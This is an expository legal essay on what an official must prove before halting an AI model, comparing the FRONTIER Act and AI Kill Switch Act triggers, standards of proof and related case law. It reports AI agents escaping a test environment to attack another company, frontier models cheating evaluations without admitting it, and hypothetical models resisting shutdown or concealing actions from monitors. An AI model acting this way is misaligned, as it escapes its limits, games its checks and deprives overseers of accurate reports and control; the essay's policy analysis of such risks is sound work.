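# Evidentiary standards for a legal finding that an AI emergency exists

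## What an emergency finding is and what has to be proved

An emergency finding is an official's formal, reasoned conclusion that a danger described in a statute is present. It gives the official a power they do not ordinarily have. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed letting an official who found an emergency halt the development or use of an advanced AI model. Such a law must specify what the official has to find before acting and how strong the evidence must be.

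Suppose that on Monday an official at the US Department of Commerce receives a report about an AI model that a company will release on Wednesday. In a capability evaluation (a test of whether a model can do something dangerous), the model gave testers what looks like sound advice on a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The testers do not know whether a novice could use the advice. By the afternoon the official has also heard, at third hand, that engineers at the company saw the same thing weeks ago and that a manager told them to drop it. The company's lawyer calls the test result a fluke. Repeating the test properly would take two weeks.

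The official may stop the release only if certain facts exist. These facts, which a statute makes a condition of using the power, are called the trigger, and the finding is the official's conclusion that they exist. A finding commits the official to a particular claim about particular facts, which other people can then check. Without one, nobody outside could tell whether the official stopped the release because the model is dangerous or because the company has made enemies in the government. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) points out that the Commerce Department disclosed no specific national-security finding when its June 2026 directive led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models.

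The legislature sets the conditions for an emergency finding in advance, and it may also oversee how the power is used. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an advanced model, would require the Secretary to send Congress a copy of each order within three days. The official gathers the evidence and makes the finding, and the developer, who usually knows the model best, responds. A court may later decide whether the official stayed within the law.

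### Four separate questions

"The evidentiary standard" for a halt can mean any of four things: the probability of harm that the trigger requires, the standard of proof, the burden of proof or the standard of review. A legislature can set each one independently, so a law that is strict on one may be very loose on another.

A trigger can require that a disaster will happen, or only that there is some chance of one. American refugee law contains both kinds of standard, and the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished them in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). One provision forbade the government to deport people whose life or freedom "would be threatened" at home, which the Court had already read to mean that persecution must be more likely than not. Another allowed the Attorney General to grant asylum to people with a "well-founded fear" of persecution, and the Court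 held that a 10 percent chance can be enough to meet that standard. Justice Stevens borrowed an illustration from the scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen: if a government kills every tenth adult man or sends him to a remote labour camp, anyone who gets out has a well-founded fear of going back.

Congress gave people who met the more demanding trigger a right to stay out of the country they feared, while those who met only the easier one depended on official discretion. The FRONTIER Act resembles the asylum provision in both respects. Its trigger is a "foreseeable and material risk" of grave harm, with no percentage attached, and the Secretary "may" issue an order but need not.

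The standard of proof is how sure the official must be that the trigger is met. In Grahl-Madsen's imaginary country, each man faces a one-in-ten danger. That figure is separate from how confident a judge should be that the country really is like that, when the only source may be a single exile newspaper.

Two hypothetical statutes illustrate the difference. The "10 percent statute" permits a halt if there is at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, and the official needs clear and convincing evidence that the chance is that high, meaning evidence that makes the conclusion highly probable. That standard has no official number, so this example uses 75 percent. The "will-happen statute" permits a halt only if disaster will happen, but the official needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning evidence that makes the conclusion more likely than not.

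The will-happen statute can be harder to satisfy than the 10 percent statute, even though its standard of proof is lower. After a day of telephone calls, the official with the test report is 80 percent sure that the result is real. The official puts the chance of disaster after release at 20 percent if the result is real and at zero if it is a fluke. The halt is lawful under the 10 percent statute, because the official is 80 percent sure that the chance exceeds 10 percent and needed to be only 75 percent sure. It is unlawful under the will-happen statute, because the overall chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent, which is far below half.

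The opposite result is possible. Suppose the official is 60 percent sure that a model has escaped its developer's control and that disaster will certainly follow, and 40 percent sure that the report is a false alarm. Disaster is then more likely than not, so the will-happen statute permits a halt. The 10 percent statute does not, because the official is only 60 percent sure that there is any danger. But such cases need unusual, all-or-nothing evidence. The table gives the lowest overall chance of disaster at which a halt could be lawful under each combination.

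| Trigger | More likely than not (just over 50%) | Clear and convincing (here 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster will happen | just over 50% | 75% |
| At least a 10% chance of disaster | just over 5% | 7.5% |

Each figure in the bottom row is the confidence required multiplied by the chance required. An official who is 75 percent sure of a 10 percent chance, and otherwise sees no danger, faces an overall chance of 7.5 percent. Raising the standard of proof from preponderance to clear and convincing increases the minimum overall chance by half, while rewording the trigger changes it tenfold, so legislators who argue only about the standard of proof overlook the larger factor.

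The legal scholar Vars (2012), in *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness*, found the same problem in American laws that allow the indefinite detention of "dangerous" sex offenders. If nobody has defined "dangerous", proof of a one percent chance of a future crime could count as clear and convincing evidence of dangerousness, and a state with good records might prove that chance very thoroughly. Vars argues that the Constitution requires legislatures and courts to set the standard of proof and the definition of danger together, and calculates a minimum likelihood of reoffending. Only one of the twenty jurisdictions with such laws required anything close to that minimum. The reasoning about how the standard of proof and the definition of danger combine carries over to AI, but the minimum itself does not, because locking up a person is not the same as suspending a product.

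The asylum example relies on a frequency, one man in ten, that somebody could in principle count. Nobody can count how often the release of a new kind of AI model ends in disaster, so "a 20 percent chance" may be no more than the official's own judgment. If the trigger refers only to that judgment, the standard of proof no longer constrains officials, because they can always be sure of what they themselves think. A drafter can avoid this by tying the trigger at least partly to facts that evidence can confirm or refute, such as what the model can do and who can get access to it.

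The burden of proof decides who loses if the evidence falls short. Suppose the official is only 60 percent sure that the chance of disaster is at least 10 percent, and the standard is still 75 percent. If the government carries the burden, the release goes ahead. If the legislature had instead required the developer to prove, to the same standard, that the chance is below 10 percent, the same evidence would leave the official only 40 percent sure of that, and the halt would stand. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary carries the burden at the developer's hearing and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. That phrase is the bill's only description of how strong the evidence for an order must be.

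The standard of review determines how closely a judge later checks the official's finding. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge who thought the chance of disaster was 4 percent could therefore uphold the order of an official who put it at 12 percent, provided the official had reasoned sensibly from the evidence. The official must still meet the standard of proof, however lightly the court checks afterwards.

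Lenient review also does little to protect an official who applies the wrong trigger. In the asylum case, the immigration judge had applied the "more likely than not" requirement to both of the applicant's claims. The U.S. Supreme Court held that whether the two triggers meant the same thing was a question of law for judges to decide. It upheld a ruling that sent the asylum claim back for a fresh decision.

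### Mistaken halts and missed emergencies

An official who decides on incomplete evidence may order a halt when there is no emergency (a mistaken halt) or fail to order one during an actual emergency (a missed emergency).

Both errors, missing a real emergency and acting on a false one, are possible even with a simple machine. Perez begins with the example of an escalator's red stop button. Before dawn on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. But a rider who presses the button without cause can injure others, because the steps stop at once.

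If the evidence stays the same, a legislature that makes halts harder to order will get fewer mistaken halts but more missed emergencies. Only better evidence reduces both. *The Problem of Civil Commitment*, a commentary on the constitutional law of confining people with mental illness, describes a demanding standard of proof as making the government bear more of the risk of error. That is a fair description of the courtroom, where the government is the party that loses, but the public bears most of the harm from a missed emergency.

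Hindsight is a poor guide to which error an official has made. Suppose the statute's trigger is a 10 percent chance of disaster, and an official correctly judges that each of a long series of models carries exactly that chance. The official will halt all of them, although only about one in ten would have caused a disaster. The other halts are still correct because those models also met the statutory threshold. A successful halt also prevents the disaster that would have proved the official right, so critics can always call it needless.

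Existing data also don't show which error is more common. Perez had two language models from different companies code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 for analysis, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of those. That is decent evidence that harmful systems tend to keep running. But many of the incidents, such as deepfakes and fraud, were far from emergencies, and a collection of harms is a poor source for finding harmless systems that somebody halted by mistake.

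### Why the danger is hard to prove

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. Such a model can write software, answer questions about biology and act through other computer programs, so its dangers depend heavily on who is using it and which safeguards are in place.

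An official worried about a catastrophe caused by a frontier model has almost no past cases to reason from, whereas an aviation regulator deciding whether to ground an aircraft has decades of crashes. Perez believes existing legal institutions can stop systems after harm is visible, but are much weaker against catastrophes that unfold too quickly for a court or agency to gather the facts.

The developer also holds most of the facts. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Early accounts described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Reports published on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI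 disclosed the incident, instead described about 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, 700 of which had joined the attack. An official who had to decide within two days would have had the victim's logs and, at best, an incorrect account of the cause.

Evidence about a model also becomes outdated quickly. A developer can retrain a model or add safeguards within weeks, so a sound test result from the spring may describe a system that no longer exists by summer. Testing methods can become outdated too, and the FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke the licence of an independent verifier whose methods new technology had made obsolete.

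An AI model may also behave in ways that spoil the test, a difficulty with no real counterpart in aviation. Perez cites a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which found that every frontier model it examined had tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably acknowledged it. A good score may therefore mean that a model is safe or that it got around the test, and the official has to find out which.

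An official may be able to prove almost beyond dispute what a model did in a particular test, and still have only a rough idea of how likely a disaster is. It is therefore far easier to prove that a trigger has been met if it is based on the model's conduct or abilities than if it is based on the probability of catastrophe, though such a trigger may also apply to models that would never have hurt anyone.

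American legislators have yet to make that choice, and no US statute in force gives an official a dedicated power to halt an AI model. Perez reported in October 2026 that Congress had enacted no such regime, and state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on July 23, the day it was introduced, and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026). By November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) treated AI legislation as a task for the newly elected Congress and warned that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation.

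## What the finding must say: the triggers in bills and laws

A legislature that creates a halt power has to decide whether an official may act on a forecast. A predictive trigger lets the official order a halt because serious harm is likely enough, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. An event trigger requires that something has already happened, such as a model resisting an instruction to shut down. On July 23, 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced one bill of each kind.

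The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has a predictive trigger, while the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has an event trigger. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system.

Neither bill is law. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer by September 17, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists that bill as in committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.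 Their wording may well reappear in later bills, because drafters reuse old text, as the FRONTIER Act's drafters did.

### The FRONTIER Act: a forecast of catastrophe

The Secretary of Commerce would have to find that a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines that as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk, in turn, is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work with the model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

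- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

To rely on the weapons item, the official with Monday's test report must show that the model's advice is not publicly available. This requires comparing the advice with public sources, because the testers might have found the same advice in a textbook or through a search engine.

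It is unclear whether other AI models count in that comparison. A separate exclusion covers information that people can get in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, so a developer cannot use a rival's chatbot to qualify for that exclusion. The weapons item has no such limit and requires only that the assistance not be "publicly available". If a rival's model already gives everyone the same help, the developer will argue that the help is public. If that argument succeeds, the release of one dangerous model would mean that the weapons item no longer covers later models with the same ability. Adding the limit to the weapons item would fix this.

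The official must also connect the advice to harm on the required scale. Advice that could at worst poison one household is not enough. Advice that leads to 51 separate poisonings by 51 people probably isn't either, since each poisoning looks like its own incident, though the bill does not define "incident". For the same reason, it is unclear whether a model that steals $2 billion in thousands of small frauds would qualify. A fall in a company's share price does not count, because the bill's definition of property excludes the lost value of equity.

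The model need not be the main cause of the harm, since a material contribution is enough. But the official still has to show that the advice would make a real difference to somebody trying to build the weapon. In the Monday example, the testers do not know whether it would.

The bill sets the required probability with the words "foreseeable and material" but defines neither. "Foreseeable" adds little in practice, because an official who can describe a risk in writing has already foreseen it. The threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the meaning of "material". An official might reasonably call a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths material, while the developer's lawyer might argue that the chance must be closer to one in ten, and the bill's text doesn't favor either reading.

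The wording on timing is even harder to apply. The risk, rather than the harm, must be "present or impending". A model that is open to everyone and gives real help with weapons presents a risk today, even if no attack comes for three years. On a literal reading, every catastrophic risk that already exists is "imminent". The word "impending" extends the trigger to risks that are about to arise, such as the risk Wednesday's release would create.

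A developer would reply that "imminent" must narrow the trigger, and other parts of the bill support that reading. When a licensed independent auditor discovers that its earlier assurances no longer hold, its report must assess whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk. That requirement would have little point if every existing catastrophic risk counted as imminent. The developer's reading is probably better, but it doesn't tell the official whether the harm has to be days or months away. A drafter could resolve this by requiring that the harm could occur before an ordinary regulatory process would prevent it.

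The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model, but the Secretary can suspend or restrict only development, deployment and internal use. To act on a fear that thieves will copy a model from a badly guarded server, the Secretary has to show that one of those three activities presents the risk.

Section 8, which creates the halt power, does not say how sure the Secretary must be of any of this. The finding must be in writing and give its factual basis and principal reasons, but an official could meet those requirements with only a suspicion. The requirement of "adequate evidence" applies at the developer's hearing, so if the developer never asks for one, the bill sets no level of evidence for the finding. The bill does set a standard for lawsuits against auditors over a death or serious injury, in which the plaintiff must prove wilful misconduct by "clear and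 convincing evidence".

The FRONTIER Act therefore sets no numerical threshold for the chance of disaster or the confidence required, so nobody can calculate the lowest overall chance at which a halt would be lawful.

### The AI Kill Switch Act: a list of events

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order under the AI Kill Switch Act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four:

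- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damages;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

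One press account described this trigger too broadly and another too narrowly. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the government could shut down models it "deems too dangerous", but the trigger would not cover a dangerous model that has done nothing. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described orders "after catastrophic incidents", but only the item on deaths and damages requires any harm, and the other three are warning signs. An event trigger can apply before a disaster if the legislature picks events that tend to come before one.

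Nobody yet knows how reliably these events precede a disaster, and some of them may be common. The loss-of-control item has no minimum severity. One of the bill's examples is a system that behaves contrary to instructions in a "high-stakes context", which could describe a hospital assistant that keeps summarising records after a doctor tells it to stop. The safeguard is that the Secretary may order only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Office of Rep. Lieu, the bill's lead sponsor, describes responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. A court that wanted to protect the assistant's maker would therefore have to rule that the order went too far, because the incident itself would satisfy the trigger.

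This item of the AI Kill Switch Act sets its casualty threshold at 10 deaths and ignores injuries, while the FRONTIER Act's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An accident that seriously injured 200 people, killed nobody and did $50 million in damage would therefore be large enough for the FRONTIER Act but too small for this item. The official must also show that the system's conduct "causes" the harm, a stricter test than the FRONTIER Act's material contribution. If a terrorist builds a weapon with a model's help, the company will argue that the terrorist caused the deaths.

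Past events are generally easier to prove than forecasts because they leave logs and witnesses. To assess interference with a shutdown instruction, for example, the official can check when the operator gave the instruction and whether the system stopped. The bill does not require that the system did the interfering, so interference by an employee would apparently count too. Concealment of an "intention" is much harder to prove because the official would need evidence of what the system was aiming at, and the system's own explanation might be part of the concealment.

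This trigger is relatively certain, but it prevents the Secretary from issuing an emergency order before an incident, because the text requires that a covered incident "has occurred". The phrase "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident" appears in the part of the bill on rulemaking, under which the Secretary must consider requiring companies to maintain a graduated set of controls for use when such evidence exists. Such a rule could make a company ready to act early, but it would not let the Secretary issue an emergency order any sooner.

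The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its faults. Excluding it is sensible because companies would have a motive to test gently if misbehaviour in a test could lead to a shutdown order. But the exclusion also removes most of the evidence available before release.

The bill's exception for testing may even exclude the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI, which lawmakers cited in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic. The government would argue that the attack was no longer red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a "controlled environment", because the AI had left that environment. OpenAI could answer that its evaluation was "other structured testing", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The government probably has the better argument, since Hugging Face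 never agreed to take part in a test. Lawmakers could settle the question by adding a sentence saying that conduct affecting systems outside the test environment is not testing. The FRONTIER Act may also change, since Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models in response to the attack, according to Kelley.

### Three test cases

The choice between the two triggers matters most when there is evidence of danger but nobody has been hurt. The table applies both bills to three such cases.

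| Situation | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model gave useful weapons advice in a test and has harmed nobody | Halt possible | No halt |
| A model hid its actions from monitors in ordinary use and caused no damage | Halt only with further evidence of catastrophic risk | Halt possible |
| A developer's AI research is speeding up sharply | Halt doubtful | No halt |

In the weapons case, an official under the FRONTIER Act can use the test result but must also show, with separate evidence for each point, that the help is not public, that somebody could use it, that its use could cause more than 50 casualties, and that the risk exists now or soon will. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, even strong evidence of this kind would not support an order. A model that deceived its testers could not be subject to one until it did something similar outside a test.

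The concealment case has the opposite result. Hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism is itself a covered incident, so an official at Homeland Security needs only the logs as evidence. A Commerce official would first have to argue that the model was "evading control" by its developer, which is plausible if the monitors were there to control it. The official would then need a reason to expect mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and that would depend heavily on what the model was hiding. Disabling a log to finish a task faster suggests much less danger than copying itself to an outside server.

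The case of accelerating research fits neither bill well. Suppose a company's models are doing most of its research, and each new model arrives in half the time of the last. Some people would regard this as the most serious of the three situations, because the company could soon have systems far more capable than anything outsiders have tested. The FRONTIER Act's remedy would cover this case, since the Secretary can suspend development and internal use. But fast research is not on the list of dangerous conduct, and the finding must concern a particular model that presents the risk. An official would have to predict that continued work on that model will lead to, say, an escape that contributes to more than 50 casualties. The speed of research could help show that such a risk is impending, but it would not be enough by itself.

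The AI Kill Switch Act does not list fast research as a triggering event, and it allows orders only after a system has misbehaved. A legislature that wants the power to stop fast research would need to write a trigger for it, perhaps a measured rate of improvement above a published limit. Officials could prove fairly easily that a company had exceeded the limit, but they would also have to act against companies whose fast research was harmless.

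### A definition borrowed from a transparency law

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. New York and Illinois also use versions of the definition. Critics object that California wrote the definition to determine what companies must disclose, and that nobody has explained why it should also determine when the government may halt a model.

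The objection has force because the same gap matters more in an emergency law. If a transparency law overlooks a danger, a company may leave it out of its published framework, but if a law granting a halt power overlooks it, the official can't use that power to stop it. Suppose a model helping to run a power grid recommends a disastrous change, a human engineer approves it, and 60 hospital patients die. The model's errors would not be a catastrophic risk as the bill defines the term, however many people they might kill, because the model gave no help with a weapon, was supervised by a human, and never evaded control.

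Removing the engineer from the example might not help. The bill's list of crimes includes murder and assault, which usually require some guilty state of mind, but not manslaughter, the usual charge for a careless killing. If an unsupervised model made a fatal mistake, an official would have to argue about whether a human who did the same thing would have committed murder. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by referring to unintended conduct, but it would permit an order only after at least 10 people had died or the damage had reached $100 million.

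The borrowed wording is also too vague for a power to halt a product. "Foreseeable and material" causes few problems in a disclosure law, because a company that is unsure can simply disclose more. Being cautious about shutting down a product is more burdensome.

The best argument for keeping the definition is that auditors and the Secretary would use the same one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes imminent catastrophic risk as the basis for both emergency orders and mandatory referrals by auditors. An auditor who found such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the halt power used a different definition, the Secretary would have to work out whether the auditor's conclusion met it when time was short.

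A definition that several states have already accepted also has a political advantage, because it gives opponents less to dispute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI rules, notes that disagreements over definitions have historically been significant obstacles to legislation. A closed list of dangerous conduct makes it harder for an official to halt a model just because its answers embarrass the government.

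But these arguments support a shared core definition, and the sponsors have already departed from the California text. California refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the FRONTIER Act refers to assistance that is not publicly available and adds cyber weapons to the list. The sponsors could also add any other conduct that the developer did not intend, which would cover the power-grid case, and keep the casualty and property thresholds as they are. Auditors would have somewhat more to check, but they and the Secretary would still use the same definition.

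### Triggers in Europe and Asia

The European Union's AI Act uses different triggers for investigating a model and for acting against it. Under article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". An alert allows the Commission to start using its powers to assess the model, but it doesn't halt anything.

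Under article 93, the Commission can request that a company reduce a danger if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk broadly, by effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Commission can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, these more drastic requests have a vaguer trigger, since they don't require serious and substantiated concern, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A company facing a recall would surely argue that a recall cannot require less justification than a request for better safeguards.

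Monday's test report would probably justify a European alert by Monday evening, but a proper evaluation would take far longer than the two days before release. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same shortage of time by keeping its trigger unchanged but letting the Secretary issue a short provisional order on a preliminary determination that the trigger is met. The European approach makes it easier to start an inquiry on thin evidence, while the American one makes it easier to stop a release.

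South Korea's trigger requires imminent harm, and Vietnam's requires serious harm. The company with accelerating research might pose an enormous danger that is still a year away, which would fail a strict test of imminence but could pass a test of seriousness. A fault about to cause minor injuries would meet the first test but not the second. The FRONTIER Act requires both imminence and seriousness, so an official acting under it has more to prove than one who must show only one of them.

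## Choosing the level of proof

Neither American bill specifies how sure the Secretary must be that the facts in its trigger exist. A drafter who wants to specify this can borrow from the standards that American courts have used for decades, which range from suspicion to near-certainty.

The standards are easiest to compare if the evidence and the claim stay the same. Suppose the official with Monday's test report has to establish only that the model can give sound advice on the difficult step in making the weapon. The evidence is still the one test and the third-hand story about the engineers, and the lawyer still argues that the test result was a fluke.

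### From suspicion to high probability

Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that point to a problem, not just a hunch. It lets a police officer briefly stop somebody in the street. A single worrying test result would satisfy it, so the official could act within minutes of reading the report.

Probable cause, which police need for an arrest or a search warrant, requires more. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as a "fair probability" that a search will find evidence of a crime. That can be less than an even chance, since the Court wrote that the preponderance standard has "no place" in the decision to issue a warrant. The police in that case had an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing in drugs, and had confirmed some of the travel it described. Lower courts had required separate proof that an informant was truthful and was in a position to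 know. The Supreme Court let strength on one point make up for weakness on the other. Under *Gates*, an officer's bare statement that he "has cause to suspect and does believe" something is still not enough, because it gives the judge nothing to assess.

The story about the engineers is weak on both points, since the official doesn't know who started it or how they knew. If the official obtained a dated message in which the manager told the team to drop the matter, the story would deserve much more weight. Together with the test, it would likely amount to probable cause.

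A reasonable belief has specific, stated grounds that a sensible person could accept, even if it is more likely false than true. The law on emergency entry into homes uses a version of this standard. In *Case v. Montana*, decided in January 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that police may enter without a warrant if they have "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that somebody inside is seriously injured or about to be. The Court declined to require probable cause, and faulted Montana's court for using a test that resembled reasonable suspicion. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case*, notes that officers do not need "ironclad proof", and that the Court's earlier decisions never specified how much proof they do need. An official facing an AI emergency must also act quickly on partial information to prevent deaths. But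 a police officer who finds nobody hurt can leave after five minutes, whereas a mistaken halt might last for weeks.

Substantial evidence is enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion, even if others would not. Courts mainly use this standard to review an agency's findings of fact, but a drafter could also apply it to the official's own decision. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a government expert testified about how many jobs a disabled construction worker could still do, but refused to hand over the private surveys behind the figures. The Supreme Court held that such a refusal does not automatically disqualify the testimony. The same reasoning would help an official whose testers withhold their questions because the questions could help somebody make a weapon.

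The same record can contain substantial evidence for opposite conclusions. One reasonable official might believe the test result, while another might believe the lawyer. A statute that required only substantial evidence would let an official order a halt even if the official thought the result was probably a fluke.

A preponderance of the evidence, the standard in most civil lawsuits, rules that out because the official has to decide which account is more likely. The official would have to ask the testers how often the model gave the answer and consider the lawyer's explanation before deciding. An official who is 80 percent sure after a day of telephone calls easily meets the standard.

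In *Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984), the Supreme Court held that clear and convincing evidence must produce an "abiding conviction" that the conclusion is highly probable. Colorado wanted to take water from a river already used in New Mexico, and it lost largely because it offered general predictions of benefits and savings with little detailed study to support them. An official whose case rests on a forecast would have the same difficulty. Monday's evidence alone would not meet the standard, even for the narrower claim about the model's advice. The official who reaches 80 percent by telephone might barely meet it, but a cautious one would want to repeat the test, and the company would release the model before the two weeks were up.

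Second-hand evidence can reach this level if there is enough of it. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York had to decide whether a man who had pleaded guilty in a hijacking case belonged to the Gambino crime family, which would mean a longer sentence. The government refused to produce its informants, but seven agents testified, relying on seventeen independent informants in all. Weinstein put the probability of membership at 80 percent or more and held that the evidence was "clear, unequivocal and convincing". Monday's official has one rumour, and ten people repeating it would add nothing unless they had learned of it separately.

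### What judges think the words mean

Weinstein also asked the judges of his district to put percentages on the standards, and printed ten sets of answers in his opinion. *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff 1982) reports a similar questionnaire sent to all federal judges, which 195 completed. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a later survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts. The table shows the range of answers in Weinstein's survey and the averages in the other two. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied.

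| Standard | Ten federal judges, 1978 | Federal judges, 1981 | 124 judges, 2007–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | not asked | 30% | 42% (22.5) |
| Probable cause | not asked | 45% | 50% (16.6) |
| Substantial evidence | not asked | 49% | not asked |
| Preponderance | 50–51% | 55% | 54% (5.4) |
| Clear and convincing | 60–75% | 75% | 73% (10.6) |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 76–95% | 90% | 90% (7.0) |

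The judges' average figures rise in the expected order, and for the three most demanding standards they hardly changed in thirty years. But individual judges disagreed widely: in McCauliff's survey, figures for probable cause ranged from 10 to 90 percent, and those for substantial evidence from 10 to 100 percent. Of the 162 judges who put a figure on substantial evidence, 74 chose 40 percent or less and 63 chose 60 percent or more. Judges agreed much more closely on clear and convincing evidence, which about two thirds put between 70 and 80 percent. Even so, in Weinstein's survey one judge put clear and convincing evidence at 75 percent and another put the criminal standard at 76 percent.

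Some of this variation may come from the method. Many judges disliked the exercise, and their most common complaint to McCauliff was that percentages misrepresent the qualitative judgments the standards call for. Ten judges put "more probable than not" below 50 percent, so some were not using the numbers as literal probabilities. The later survey questioned judges who happened to be attending training courses. A judge might also write 30 percent on a form and still demand much more before approving a real search. These problems affect every row of the table, but the answers vary most for suspicion and probable cause.

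A drafter who relies on words alone will therefore get a fairly predictable result from "preponderance" or "clear and convincing", and a much less predictable one from "reasonable suspicion" or "probable cause". This is awkward because emergency powers tend to use the less demanding standards. Choosing probable cause to make halts easier might also make little difference, since judges in the later survey placed it less than five percentage points below preponderance.

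Adding a number to the verbal standard may help. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 1985 experiment by Kagehiro and Stanton, in which students acted as jurors in mock criminal trials. Changing the verbal definition of the standard had no effect on their verdicts, but when the researchers gave the standard as 51, 71 or 91 percent, higher figures produced more acquittals. Research on climate reports also found that words and numbers together worked best. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 percent, but members of the public took it to mean 65 to 75 percent. A statute could therefore require "clear and convincing evidence, meaning a probability of about 75 percent or more".

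Judge Richard Posner has objected that numerical probabilities are unlikely to help juries. An official who has technical staff and must give written reasons is better able to use them. The number would still be a judgment rather than a measurement, but two officials who disagreed would at least know whether they disagreed about the evidence or the standard.

The exact figure will often be irrelevant. Weinstein estimated that in criminal trials it matters in no more than one case in ten, because guilt is usually either obvious or very doubtful. Officials who have two days to decide about an unfamiliar model should expect close cases more often than criminal courts do.

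### When the statute names no standard

In an ordinary civil case, a court will usually apply the preponderance standard if the statute doesn't specify one. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously confirmed this in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over whether a food distributor owed its sales representatives overtime pay. The company had lost in the lower courts, which required it to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the workers were exempt from overtime pay. The Court recognised exceptions where a statute or the Constitution requires a higher standard, and in rare cases where the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual, such as removing citizenship.

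A Secretary who makes a finding is not a party to a lawsuit, so that rule does not apply directly. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, sets a default for their formal hearings. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the securities regulator had permanently barred a mutual-fund manager from working with investment advisers. He argued that the regulator should have had to prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court held that a preponderance was enough, although the Act's phrase is "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". A drafter who writes "substantial evidence" should therefore say whether it means the preponderance standard of *Steadman* or the much lower threshold of *Biestek*, since it could be read either way.

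The *Steadman* rule covers hearings that a statute requires an agency to decide "on the record". The FRONTIER Act does not use that phrase for the developer's hearing and sets its own standard, "adequate evidence". Federal purchasing rules use the same term for suspending a contractor suspected of misconduct, and define it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission has occurred. If a court borrowed that definition, the government could win the hearing even if the evidence suggested that the danger probably did not exist.

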